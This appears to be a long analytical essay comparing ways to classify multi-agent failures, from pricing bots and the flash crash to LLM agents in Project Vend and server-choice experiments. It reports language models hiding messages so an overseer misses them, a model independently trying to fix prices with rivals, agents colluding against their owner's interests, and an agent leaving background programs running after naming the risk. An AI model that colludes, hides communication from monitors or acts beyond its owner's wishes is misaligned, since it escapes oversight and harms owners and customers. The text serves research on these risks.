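Ash similarly identified problems without acting on them. When the user asked what would happen with ten self-updating files instead of one, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left its two background programs running and offered to build a larger version. It also correctly diagnosed Flux's confusion about its own messages but did nothing about it.

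*Institutional AI* tested a written rule more systematically. Pairs of language models ran competing firms in a simulated market and repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. A ban on collusion written into their instructions did not reliably reduce it. When a separate system monitored the market and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The models evidently responded more to the penalties than to the instruction not to collude. Here the goal of profit, which the ban left in place, does help explain the behaviour.

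Instructions that specified an action seem to have been better evidence of what the agents would do than instructions that stated an aim. Anyone who had read the relay instruction could have predicted that Ash and Flux would keep talking, but Cash's sales targets gave no reason to expect the talk of eternal transcendence.

### Goals and reaction rules in the same prompt

Kenton and colleagues' test gives more reason to think that these agents had goals of their own than that the booksellers' programs did. Ash stopped checking files once further checks found nothing new, and stronger instructions changed what Cash did. But the agents' owners and the person who gave the relay instruction also had goals.

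For the booksellers, we could imagine different goals while keeping the pricing rules the same. This is harder with a language model, because the same prompt can contain both a goal and rules for how to respond. In its stronger instructions, Anthropic might have given Cash a new goal, such as caring more about profit, or a new rule, such as to stop writing once business was finished. Without the wording, we can't tell which of the two worked.

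Ko and Geiping's experiment comes closer to separating them. They normally had one copy of a model support a proposal and another oppose it. When they made both copies neutral participants instead, the broad pattern stayed the same, and the models still ended in separate regions. The models' training therefore seems to have shaped the conversations more than their assigned sides did, at least in debates where nothing depended on the result.

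The relay instruction would have kept Ash and Flux replying whether they were discussing coordination or arguing about football. A strong concern for the owner's costs would have stopped them only if it had overridden the instruction.

### Agreement as a failure

"Miscoordination" is a poor label for Cash and Claudius's conversations, though it technically applies because the agents had the same owner, who would have preferred them to be silent overnight. The language models that blocked the ambulance followed different conventions, whereas Cash and Claudius took turns, responded to each other's points and agreed about everything. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to make miscoordination rarer, but it is hard to see how it could have helped here. In Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's terms, the agents cooperated well, but their owner had lost control of what they were cooperating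 on.

The instruction in the relay conversation came from a third party. If a real attacker had given it to waste the owner's money, the attacker's and owner's goals would have been opposed. Stopping the loop would then have made the attacker worse off, so even the broad definition of conflict might not apply. Hammond and colleagues' risk factor of multi-agent security, which covers attacks that work through several agents, describes that case better. In the actual experiment, everyone was a researcher who wanted to see what would happen, so a nine-day loop was a successful result.

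Collusion, defined as unwanted cooperation, describes part of Project Vend well. Anthropic had appointed Cash partly to restrain Claudius, but Cash approved most of what Claudius asked for. There is no sign that the agents planned this, and a shared tendency to please customers would be enough to explain it. The term is less useful for describing the overnight messages, which brought neither agent any advantage.

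Agreement can also make a group less accurate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting exercise in which agents criticised one another's estimates and the pressure to agree suppressed a minority view. The paper treats this as a communication breakdown, although every agent received the others' messages.

Anthropic noted that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the two ran on the same model. The company had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs, which left Claudius to concentrate on selling food and drinks.

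## Why loops can fail under shared and opposed goals alike

Cash and Claudius agreed about everything, while the two bidding bots on Ethereum each tried to win the whole prize. Both pairs kept responding to each other after there was nothing left to gain. The table below applies the four questions from the first section to each incident. It leaves out the Wikipedia reverts that were routine maintenance because nothing failed in them.

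| Case | Whose goals, and did the programs have any of their own? | How the goals compared | Would all parties have preferred another available outcome? | Would different goals have prevented it, with the same rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon textbook | The sellers'; no | Partly opposed | Yes | No |
| Medicine retailers | The sellers'; no | Partly opposed | No, the sellers gained | Yes, for the slower shops |
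| Project Nessie, as alleged | Amazon's and the other shops'; no | Partly opposed | No, Amazon gained | Yes |
| Flash crash, E-mini | The traders'; no | Partly opposed | Not clearly, since some buyers gained | No |
| Flash crash, shares | The dealers' and investors'; people made many decisions | Partly opposed | Yes, for the cancelled trades | Yes for dealers, no for stop-loss orders |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | The owners'; no | Nearly the same | Yes, slightly | No |
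| Dispute over Mathbot's lists | The owners'; no | Partly opposed | Yes | No for the bots, yes for the owners' refusal to change them |
| CyberBot II and AnomieBOT | The owners'; no | The same | Yes | No |
| Waymo's honking cars | Waymo's; the horn had none | The same | Yes | No |
| AWS, deleted address | Amazon's; no | The same | Yes | No |
| AWS, overloaded queue | Amazon's; no | The same | Yes | No |
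| Free Coin auction | The bot owners'; apparently not | Partly opposed | Yes, slightly | Not during the auction |
| Trial-and-error bots on Base | The bot owners'; apparently not | Partly opposed | Probably | Yes, because the owners adjusted |
| Cash and Claudius | Anthropic's; probably some | The same | Yes | Unclear, since one prompt held both goals and rules |
| Ash and Flux | The researchers'; probably some | The same | No, the researchers wanted a loop | No, unless a goal overrode the instruction to reply |

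### Where the cases agree and differ

Whether the goals were shared or opposed doesn't reliably predict the answer in the last column. The answer is "no" for Waymo and AWS, where the goals were the same, and for the booksellers and the futures traders, whose goals partly clashed. In all these cases the programs followed fixed rules. Where the answer is "yes", people were adjusting to results. Share dealers decided whether to return to the market, and bot owners on Base made fewer attempts once each attempt cost more.

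A fixed rule guarantees a "no", so the number of fixed rules is more informative than the number of "no" answers. But these incidents became known because they were odd, expensive or unusually well documented, so the table is weak evidence of how common each kind of failure is.

Goals explain most where one party profited, as the medicine retailers did and as Amazon did if the FTC is right about Project Nessie.

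Some of the failures had no loop. The AWS programs deleted the address in a single sequence of steps, and frequent parking could explain most of the honking. The clearest loops are the textbook prices, the selling in the E-mini, the AWS queue, and the edits by Mathbot and FrescoBot. In these loops, the program owners' goals ranged from identical to partly opposed. Even the futures traders shared an interest in a working market. Because none of the incidents involved completely opposed goals, that case needs an invented example.

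### Three controllers with the same goal

Suppose three programs control the amount of water in a tank and share the goal of keeping it at exactly 100 litres. Each can add or remove water, and all three read the level at the same moment. The level is 97, so each program adds the missing 3 litres, which brings the tank to 106. Each then removes 6 litres, leaving 88. Each adds 12, and the level reaches 124. The error doubles every round, from 3 litres to 6, 12 and then 24.

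If *n* controllers each correct a fraction *k* of the error, together they correct *kn* times the error. What remains is

new error = (1 − *kn*) × old error

The level settles only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so *kn* must be between 0 and 2. In the example, *k* is 1 and *n* is 3, so the factor is −2. If each program corrected a third of the error, *kn* would be 1 and the tank would reach 100 litres at once.

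One of these programs running alone (*n* = 1) removes the whole error in a single round, but two together make the value swing between 97 and 103 forever. The right setting depends on the number of programs. A correction of one third is ideal for three programs, but with twelve it triples the error each round.

The programs need smaller corrections or a different order of events. If they acted in turn, each reading the level after the last change, the first would add 3 litres and the others would have nothing to do. Giving the target more weight in each program, or confirming that they all share it, would not help.

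### Two players with opposite goals

Now suppose that two players each choose a number, *x* for player 1 and *y* for player 2. Player 1 receives

−*x*²/2 + *cxy* + *y*²/2

and player 2 receives the exact negative. Whatever one gains, the other loses. The constant *c* determines how much each player's best choice depends on the other's.

Player 1 controls only *x*. Its payoff changes with *x* at the rate −*x* + *cy*, which is zero when *x* = *cy*, so that is its best reply. The same calculation for player 2 gives *y* = −*cx*. If both choose 0, neither has a reason to move. Suppose they start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and each then repeatedly makes the best reply to the other's previous choice:

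| Round | *x* and *y* when *c* = 0.5 | *x* and *y* when *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 and −0.5 | 0 and −2 |
| 2 | −0.25 and 0 | −4 and 0 |
| 3 | 0 and 0.125 | 0 and 8 |
| 4 | 0.0625 and 0 | 16 and 0 |

Each round multiplies the players' distance from zero by *c*, so their replies shrink toward zero when *c* is 0.5 and grow when it is 2, even though the players' interests are completely opposed in both cases.

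More cautious players can settle even when *c* is 2. If each moves a fifth of the way towards its best reply every round, the distance shrinks by about 11% a round. In general, they settle if they move less than 2/(1 + *c*²) of the way each round, which is 40% when *c* is 2.

The taxonomy omits games of pure opposition, so for these two players "failure" means only that they never settle. Any wider harm would fall on people who depend on *x* and *y* staying small.

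### When both sides learn

The water controllers never check whether their corrections work. A program that learns from its results often does better when it is the only learner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a lone learner's own objective gives it a quantity that improves as it learns, but that several learners generally have no single quantity that all of them are improving.

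Congestion games, in which an agent's cost depends on how many others use the same resource, are an exception. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's cost is 0.5 for every car on the chosen road. Each driver's cost is then 1 if they share a road and 0.5 if they take different roads. Their costs are equal in every outcome, so in this small version they have the same goals even in the strict sense.

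Every congestion game has a potential function, a number that changes by exactly as much as the cost of any one driver who switches. For the two drivers, the potential is 1.5 when they share a road and 1 when they separate, so a driver who leaves a shared road saves 0.5 and lowers the potential by the same amount. If drivers switch one at a time, and only to save money, the potential keeps falling until no driver can save by switching.

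Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, asked what happens when the drivers learn at the same time. Each driver keeps a probability of choosing each road. After every round, the driver multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller for roads with a higher expected cost *C*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a learning rate *ε*, the factor is 1 − *εC* in one version of the method and (1 − *ε*) to the power *C* in another. Researchers often treat the two versions as interchangeable.

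The analysis assumes that drivers know the expected cost of both roads and never reduce their learning rate. In the main example, the learning rate is just below 1 and both drivers start with the same probabilities, say a 40% chance of taking the first road. In the power version, this chance goes to 64%, 30%, 76%, 19% and 84%, and eventually alternates between about 14% and 86%. The drivers then share a road three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they chose by tossing coins. In the other version, the chance goes from 40% to 50% in one round and stays there.

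Both versions have the same goals, roads and learning rate, and differ only in the formula for reacting to costs. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the version with 1 − *εC* settles in every congestion game, with any number of agents, as long as that factor stays above zero. Settling does not guarantee success, however, because drivers who each choose by coin toss still share a road half the time.

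The alternation is also fragile, because in this example it requires two identical drivers and a learning rate above about 0.9997. If one driver started at 40% and the other at 41%, the gap would roughly triple each round at first, and after five rounds each driver would almost always have a road to itself. The Waymo cars facing each other in Miami may have had the same problem, if identical rules made both wait.

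Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that when one road is slightly worse than the other and the learning rate is even higher, the power version has cycles of every length. It also has infinitely many starting points from which the probabilities never settle into any cycle, which is called Li-Yorke chaos. Those starting points could be a tiny share of the total, so the proof does not show that chaos is typical. The drivers' goals also differ slightly in this game, because each wants the other to take the worse road.

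Learning that never settles can still be predictable. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) treats regular cycles as a middle case between settling and chaos, because play keeps changing in a pattern that an observer can understand.

### The same method with different goals

In the road example, changing the learning method alone changed the result. The goals can matter too. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) compares two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss with games in which both sides receive the same payoff. It studies the power version of the drivers' method and an "optimistic" variant, which tries to anticipate a trend by counting the latest payoffs twice and subtracting the previous ones.

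The technique is to calculate whether the volume of a small region of starting points grows or shrinks as the players learn. If it grows exponentially, nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different play, and a tiny rounding error can make a forecast badly wrong.

| Learning method | Opposed goals | Shared goals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Volume grows | Volume shrinks |
| Optimistic | Volume shrinks | Volume grows |

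The goals therefore have opposite effects under the two methods, so predicting whether the volume will grow requires knowing both the goals and the method.

In rock-paper-scissors, one of the unstable cases, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. But even when they start arbitrarily close to that equilibrium, the standard method can lead both players to stick almost entirely to one choice for long periods.

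These results assume small learning steps and players who know what every option would have earned. Smaller steps only slow the instability. According to *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019), the number of rounds a small difference takes to double is at most proportional to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is now the step size. Making the step one-tenth as large therefore raises this upper limit about a hundredfold.

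Cheung and Piliouras acknowledge that volume is an imperfect measure of stability. A cloud can shrink in volume while growing longer in one direction, so a "shrinks" entry in the table does not guarantee that play will settle. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) extended the chaos results to games between the extremes of fully shared and fully opposed goals.

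### More players and longer memories

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) varied the relation between goals more gradually. They generated games with random payoffs and used one setting to vary the players' payoffs from completely opposed, through unrelated, to identical. The players scored each action by what it would have earned in past rounds, gave older rounds less weight, and chose high-scoring actions more often.

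Players who forgot quickly or responded weakly to the scores settled on the same strategies wherever they started, whether their goals were shared or opposed. When players had long memories and opposed goals, their play usually became chaotic. When they had long memories and shared goals, they settled on one of many possible sets of strategies, depending on where they started. Some of these could be much worse than others, just as a group can get stuck with a bad convention.

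Adding players made it harder to settle. For unrelated payoffs, Sanders and colleagues derived a simple condition. Divide the rate at which players forget by the strength of their response to the scores. For *p* players, play settles on a single point only if the result exceeds

√(2.718 × (*p* − 1))

The threshold is 1.65 for two players and 4.95 for ten. A way of reacting that is safe for a few players may be unsafe for many, as with the water controllers.

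The formula assumes that each player has a very large number of possible actions, but the simulations had at most five players, with only four actions each when there were five. Random payoffs lack the structure of a real market, and the paper reports measuring chaos without presenting the measurements. Still, this is the strongest evidence among these studies that how goals relate affects stability, because lasting chaos appeared when goals were opposed and not when they were shared.

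### How learning programs differ from fixed rules

Unlike the booksellers' programs, a learning program takes payoffs as inputs, so different payoffs can change its behaviour while it is running.

The size of the payoffs can determine whether a loop settles, even when everyone's preferences stay the same. In the power version with the two identical drivers, each round near 50% multiplies their error by 1 − *L*/4, where *L* is −ln(1 − *ε*), a measure of how strongly they react to costs. This has the same form as the water controllers' 1 − *kn*. If *L* is 6, the factor is −0.5 and the drivers settle at 50%. If every cost doubles, both drivers still rank every outcome as before and still agree completely, but the effect is the same as doubling *L*. The factor becomes −2, and they no longer settle.

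*Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes a game with two roads, one where delays grow with traffic and one where the delay is fixed. The drivers' choices over time depend only on the penalty for delay multiplied by the step size, and they can be chaotic if that product is large enough. For a program of this kind, making the penalty ten times as large has the same effect as making the program react ten times as strongly.

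This makes the fourth question harder to answer for learning programs than for fixed ones. Different payoffs might well have prevented a failure, but cutting everyone's payoffs equally would have worked by weakening the programs' reactions, without bringing their goals closer together.

### Large populations and running systems

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies congestion games with so many agents that each has little influence. Researchers have usually regarded these games as very stable. But the guarantee of stability requires agents to become less responsive to delays as the population grows, much as each of *n* water controllers has to correct a smaller share of the error. Agents that instead respond to the delays they experience can fall into cycles or chaos.

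The damage can be large. If each driver's travel time on a road rises as the *p*th power of traffic, the average travel time in some networks is 2ᵖ times the best possible, or 16 times for *p* = 4. The ratio is the same when everyone crowds onto one of two identical roads instead of splitting evenly.

Piliouras also co-wrote the 2017 and 2020 studies and Hammond and colleagues' report, so this work is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Readers can check the proofs, but that won't show whether their assumptions fit real software. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) lists automated bidding in auctions among the applied settings where theorists have found cycles or chaos.

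Language models can also all switch between options at the same time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and let them choose between two simulated servers. One server could complete six jobs a round and the other two. In one test, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had accepted and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose the larger server, the ten it rejected moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting moved back.

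When the agents could not see these counts, most of those rejected tried the larger server again, and the group finished sooner. The agents completed every job either way, so the swings only delayed the work.

In another test, nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 knew, with one round left, that the larger server was working again after an outage. All nine chose it, so three failed while the smaller server's two places stayed empty. This happened in all 24 trials in which the agents had a full description of how the server could recover. Unlike the overfishing on the lake, this failure did not come from self-interest, because any one agent could have guaranteed its own success by switching to the smaller server.

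For two other models, Ezaki and colleagues improved the result by giving each agent a different number, without any instruction on how to use it. These agents spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs than groups whose members all received the same number, although overall they chose each server about as often as before. Like the one-point gap between the two drivers, the numbers gave otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently.

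How a language model's input is presented can matter as much as its content, so the presentation is in effect part of the model's reaction rule. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle and let them move after reading where the others were. Groups of GPT agents lined up when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. Groups of Claude agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings for how much the agents influenced one another.

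Agents that can see one another's choices may also reinforce them. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had language models recommend unfamiliar songs, a task that did not require them to compete. When the models saw running totals of earlier recommendations, some songs became runaway favourites for reasons increasingly unrelated to their appeal. The models were generally more prone to this than people and less able to correct it.

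In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) looked for a loop between programs with opposed tasks on a 5G test network with simulated radio. A delay program gives one service a larger share of capacity when its messages arrive late. An energy program lowers the limit on total capacity when some of it appears idle. The energy program can therefore cut spare capacity that the delay program needs, which causes more delays. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang predict endless swings if the programs' combined reaction is greater than 1 and both act on old information, but they only sketch the proof.

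The measurements support the prediction only in part. With both programs running, the capacity limit moved by an average of 8.4 units out of 51 after the first 40 seconds. It did not move when only the delay program was running, but that program cannot change the limit. The comparison lacks a run with the energy program alone. When traffic surged a second time, the limit moved in only three of five runs.

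Hashemi Natanzi and Tang then added an arbiter that checked each proposed change and enforced an eight-second wait between changes to the same setting. Movement of the limit fell to 0.4 units. But of the 548 changes the arbiter refused, 537 would have led to more capacity being promised than the limit allowed, and only 11 came too soon. The arbiter seems to have worked mostly by blocking the energy program's changes, and much less by slowing the loop.

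If a single network operator owned both programs, as in this design, the swings would count as miscoordination when judged by the operator's goals, even though the programs have opposed tasks.

### How goals affect the strength of a reaction

The examples show that knowing whether goals are shared or opposed is not enough to predict whether a loop will settle. Hammond and colleagues describe their risk factors as "largely independent of the agents' precise incentives", and "largely" is justified because goals still influence which rules owners choose, how strongly those rules react, and whether anyone wants to change them.

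Suppose the three water controllers belong to different firms, and the tank's owner pays each firm for every litre it adds or removes. A firm would earn more by correcting all of the error than by correcting a third of it, so each would prefer *k* = 1, and the bigger swings would bring them all more work. A single firm that wanted only a steady level would choose *k* = 1/3 as soon as it understood the problem. The water level would follow the same formula in both cases, but with a different value of *k* because the firms' goals differ.

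Competition on Ethereum likewise rewarded owners whose bots reacted faster, whereas nothing comparable pushed bordeebook towards a markup of 27%.

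## Classifying by mechanism, and the case for keeping incentives

We can't tell whether a loop will settle from how the owners' goals relate. We can instead sort incidents by what happened in the system, regardless of what the owners wanted. Computer scientists and safety engineers were doing this long before anyone defined the three failure modes, often for systems without AI.

### Symptoms, mistaken models and missing controls

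The simplest method is to sort incidents by symptom. Mogul's 2006 paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* describes unwanted behaviour that is hard to predict from a system's components. His categories include oscillation, unwanted synchronisation and deadlock, in which each part waits for another. According to Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, most of Mogul's examples come from operating systems and networks that became slower or less fair but did not fail outright. In one example, the routers that direct internet traffic drift into sending their regular updates at the same moment. Rushby compares such problems to phantom traffic jams, which are a property of the traffic as a whole rather than of any single car.

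Some of the incidents fit these categories easily. Mathbot and FrescoBot oscillated, and the two Waymo cars in Miami were probably deadlocked. The textbook price did neither, so it needs an extra category such as runaway growth. Knowing the symptom is also little help in choosing a repair, because Mathbot's lists kept changing back and forth both when the owners had no real disagreement and when they argued for two months.

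Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, looks instead at what agents get wrong about one another. In his account, an agent pursues a goal through a metric, a measurable stand-in for the goal, and relies on a simplified model of the world. Other agents' actions can break the link between the metric and the goal. He lists five ways for this to happen:

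- accidental steering, where several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate;
- coordination failure, where agents clash although their goals could be compatible;
- adversarial optimisation, where an opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's model;
- input spoofing and filtering, where an opponent supplies false or selective evidence;
- goal co-option, where an opponent alters the system that a victim runs on or relies on.

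One of his models shows how accidental steering can happen even when everyone has the same goal. Suppose, using invented figures, that three agents each choose a number. Each agent receives 20 plus the total if the total is 10 or less, and 20 minus the total if it is higher. If each chooses 3, the total is 9 and each receives 29. But each agent sees only its own number and assumes a higher one is better, so all three move to 4. The total is now 12, and each receives 8.

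Manheim cites the textbook as an example of accidental steering. It fits in one respect, because a seller gains from a higher price only until the price exceeds what readers will pay. But the booksellers' programs only applied a multiplier and had no metric to improve. The flash crash fits better, because the mutual fund's program relied on a misleading metric, trading volume.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. In her method, investigators ask whether a person or program failed to act when it should have, acted when that was dangerous, acted at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. They also ask whether the controller had a false picture of what it was controlling. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgement in autonomous systems, similarly notes that controllers can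 cause an accident together even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

Manheim himself classified the textbook. The other entries in this table apply the three methods to cases their authors did not necessarily discuss.

| Method | Textbook | Flash crash | Deleted AWS address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mogul's symptoms | Runaway growth, which needs a new category | Runaway selling, then many dealers withdrawing together | No close match, though the stuck Enactors resemble a deadlock |
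| Manheim's failure modes | Accidental steering | Accidental steering | Accidental steering, loosely |
| Leveson's controls | No price limit, and nobody checking | No price limit on the fund's sale, and no trading pauses for individual shares | One Enactor checked too early, and another deleted a plan in use |

Leveson's questions are the most useful for repairs, because each answer identifies something to add or change. They also distinguish the two faults at AWS, which the label "miscoordination" does not. But with hindsight, an investigator can think of a control that would have prevented nearly any accident, so "missing control" fits nearly every case, much as "conflict" fits nearly every incident among rivals.

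### Who gained, and whether anyone meant it

An accident and a fraud can produce the same price movement, so a list of symptoms isn't enough to tell them apart. Leveson deliberately leaves blame out of her method because looking for a culprit tends to end an investigation too early. The analysis covers why a decision seemed sensible at the time, which can include commercial pressure, but it doesn't focus on who profited.

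Project Nessie shows why this matters. If the FTC's allegations are true, a control analysis might find that the rival shops' programs didn't check whether Amazon's price increases were worth following. That finding would help the shops, but by itself it would attribute the fault to their software and overlook Amazon, which allegedly profited from it.

Manheim keeps more information about intent, since three of his five categories involve an opponent. He notes that commenters on Eisen's blog suggested exploiting crude pricing rules to get discounts. Someone could list a book they did not have at a very low price, wait for a seller's program to lower its price in response, and then buy the seller's copy. Manheim classifies this as input spoofing, so the same pricing rule can be involved in an accident or a deception, depending on who supplies the other price.

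However, he counts an interaction as a failure only if an agent's behaviour makes its own outcome worse because of what others do. The medicine retailers earned more by reacting to one another while their customers paid more, so their interaction was not a failure by this definition.

A newer term, "algorithmic collision", does not refer to gain or intent. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, use it for harmful interactions between systems, particularly when the systems or the people running them are unaware of the others. Their example is a dinner party where the host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest thought it rude to leave food on a plate. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until somebody explained the problem.

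Chiodo and Müller apply the term "collision" to the textbook, the flash crash and a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital. A technician had forgotten to copy new code to one of the firm's servers, so the system did not record completed orders as complete and kept placing them again. This cost the firm $460 million in 45 minutes. Chiodo and Müller also say that Sarao's spoofing partly triggered the flash crash. If so, "collision" covers both a deliberate deception and a technician's mistake.

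Their proposed remedies include a public register of algorithms and licences for the firms that use them. They point out that the number of possible interactions falls faster than the number of systems. Cutting ten systems to five, for example, cuts the possible pairs from 45 to 10. But a register would have done little to help the booksellers, who could already see each other's prices, or AWS, which owned both Enactors.

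### Whether the risk factors already answer the objection

Defenders of the incentive-based categories can reply that Hammond and colleagues never claimed that goals explain everything. Hammond and colleagues classify the flash crash under risk factors alone. On this view, anyone who criticises "conflict" as an explanation of the crash is attacking a claim that Hammond's group did not make.

This is a good reply about the crash. But Hammond and colleagues introduce the risk factors as mechanisms through which the three failure modes arise. If they are only that, the crash should have a failure mode too. The alternative is to accept that a risk factor can be the whole explanation. Hammond and colleagues nearly say this when they mention failures due to incompetence or vulnerability, and saying it plainly would remove the inconsistency without changing any category.

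They also describe how factors might combine over time. Missing information might start a conflict, destabilising dynamics might escalate it, and a lack of trust might prevent a settlement. Using the scheme this way is more convincing than choosing one label for a whole incident, because it allows goals to matter at some stages and not at others.

### Who would pay for a safer rule

A stronger defence is that owners' goals determine which rules their programs follow. Hammond and colleagues say that competition forces trading firms to use programs much faster than the people supervising them. A firm that slowed down alone would lose trades to its rivals. A firm might also refuse to pay for a safeguard that mostly benefits others.

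In a hypothetical example, ten dealers trade the same shares, and a safeguard would cost the dealer who installs it $3 million and save each of the ten $1 million in expected losses. The safeguard is worth $10 million to the group, but the dealer who buys it loses $2 million overall, so nobody buys it. In general, if a safeguard costs *c* and saves each of *n* parties an amount *b*, the group benefits when *c* is less than *nb*, but the buyer benefits only when *c* is less than *b*. When *c* is between *b* and *nb*, the parties' separate interests can explain why the safeguard is missing.

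This fits the share dealers in the flash crash. A dealer who kept bidding would have helped everyone who needed a working market but borne the risk of large losses alone. It also fits the race for speed on Ethereum, where an owner who chose a slower bot would have lost more prizes.

It does not fit the textbook pricing incident. A price cap would have cost profnath almost nothing and given it a better chance of selling the book, so *b* was greater than *c*. Rivalry can explain why profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper, but not why it set no upper limit, which was more plausibly due to inattention. The mutual fund also had its own reason to set a minimum price, because it was selling into a falling market.

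When one firm owns all the programs, it bears all the costs of a safeguard and gets all the benefits. AWS still had the fault, although it ran three Enactors and checked the age of each plan. The argument could still apply if we include the customers, who bore much of the loss from the outage. AWS might have tested its recovery procedures more thoroughly if it had borne all of that loss itself. But then the relevant difference is between the owner and outsiders, whereas "miscoordination" describes how the programs' goals relate to each other. The same is true of Waymo and the neighbours its cars woke.

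The defence therefore holds for some of the incidents and gives investigators a reason to ask why an owner chose a rule, but it does not show that competing goals led to every bad rule.

### Whether more capable agents change the picture

Another reason to keep the categories is Hammond and colleagues' forecast that greater capability will reduce miscoordination but may worsen conflict and collusion. If they are right, knowing how the agents' goals compare would help predict which problems will last, even if it cannot explain a particular accident.

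Manheim is less optimistic about agents with shared goals. He expects more sophisticated systems to trigger more of the failures he describes, including accidental steering, because each agent's model of the others remains incomplete. Agents that optimise harder also push a system further from the conditions they know.

The evidence for an increase in collusion is suggestive. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that another could read it without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-2 showed no ability to do this, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. The models were told to hide the message, so the results show a growing ability to collude but not a growing tendency.

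According to Jurcys and Fenwick, the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had independently tried to coordinate prices with rival agents in a simulated business. The model was fairly advanced at the time, but one report about one model cannot establish a trend. The market experiment in *Institutional AI* cannot settle the matter either, because it compared systems of rules, not weaker and stronger models. The paper also cites earlier research suggesting that some apparent collusion among pricing programs comes from poor exploration of the alternatives. A more capable program might explore better and compete harder.

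Models' dispositions seem to matter as well as their capabilities. Vallinder and Hughes had populations of three language models play a repeated game that tested cooperation, in which later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude models cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time, GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini was often below 60%, even though the models had similar capabilities at the start.

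Miscoordination persists in models from 2026, as shown by the crowding onto one server in Ezaki and colleagues' experiments. None of these studies tests the whole forecast, which would require running weaker and stronger models through the same tasks, once with shared payoffs and once with partly opposed ones. Until somebody does this, the forecast is a reasonable hypothesis. It is also a reason to record goals in incident reports, since otherwise nobody could check it against real cases.

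### The labels now in use

Recent classifications mostly mix goals with mechanisms. *Institutional AI* summarises several. Reid and colleagues (2025) list cascading failures, poor communication, conformity, agents that misjudge what others know, and "monoculture collapse" (many agents failing together because they are too alike). Their list also includes mixed-motive dynamics, which describe how agents' goals relate, alongside these mechanisms. Bisconti and colleagues (2025) sort collective risks by scale, from small groups to whole systems.

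Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 types of failure in language-model teams is closer to a guide for fixing them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches their three classes of failure to three places for checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for finished work.

Writers who use the three failure modes do not always define them the same way. Jurcys and Fenwick describe miscoordination as individually rational agents producing a poor collective result, and cite the prisoner's dilemma as a classic model. That game has the same structure as the overfished lake, which Hammond and colleagues would call conflict.

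The flash crash has been labelled especially inconsistently, with one description suggesting too little coordination and another too much. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites it when discussing accidents that happen when AI agents cannot communicate and coordinate effectively. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns that huge numbers of agents, each doing what it should, might "inadvertently collude" and cause something like a flash crash across all networked systems.

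"Inadvertent collusion" is a sensible phrase for pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without anyone planning it, because the sellers profit at their customers' expense. It is misleading for a cascade that hurts nearly everyone, such as the hypothetical 2028 disaster that Schneier on Security describes. The disaster begins with a bug at a large internet provider. Agents at many companies rent replacement servers, and agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock customers out. Companies then switch to their own servers, and the extra demand for electricity leads the power companies' agents to impose blackouts.

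The cloud firms' agents in this story misread a signal, much as the AWS load balancers did when they removed healthy machines. Nobody cooperates at anyone else's expense. It is more useful to ask why the agents mistook customers for attackers than to search for secret messages and profits, as an investigator looking for collusion would. One of the article's proposals, a universal identification system for agents, addresses that question better than the collusion label does.

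### A label with two parts

One solution is to give each incident two labels, one for how the goals compared and one for the mechanism. Hammond and colleagues already do this for eight of their 13 case studies. For example, they label simulated military escalation between language models as both conflict and destabilising dynamics.

Mathbot is the best argument for keeping the label for goals. Its loop with FrescoBot and the dispute over its lists had the same mechanism, but only the dispute required the owners to negotiate. The AWS outage is an argument for classifying by mechanism instead. The deleted address and the overloaded queue both involved programs with one owner, but engineers had to repair a race condition to fix the first and reduce a backlog to fix the second.

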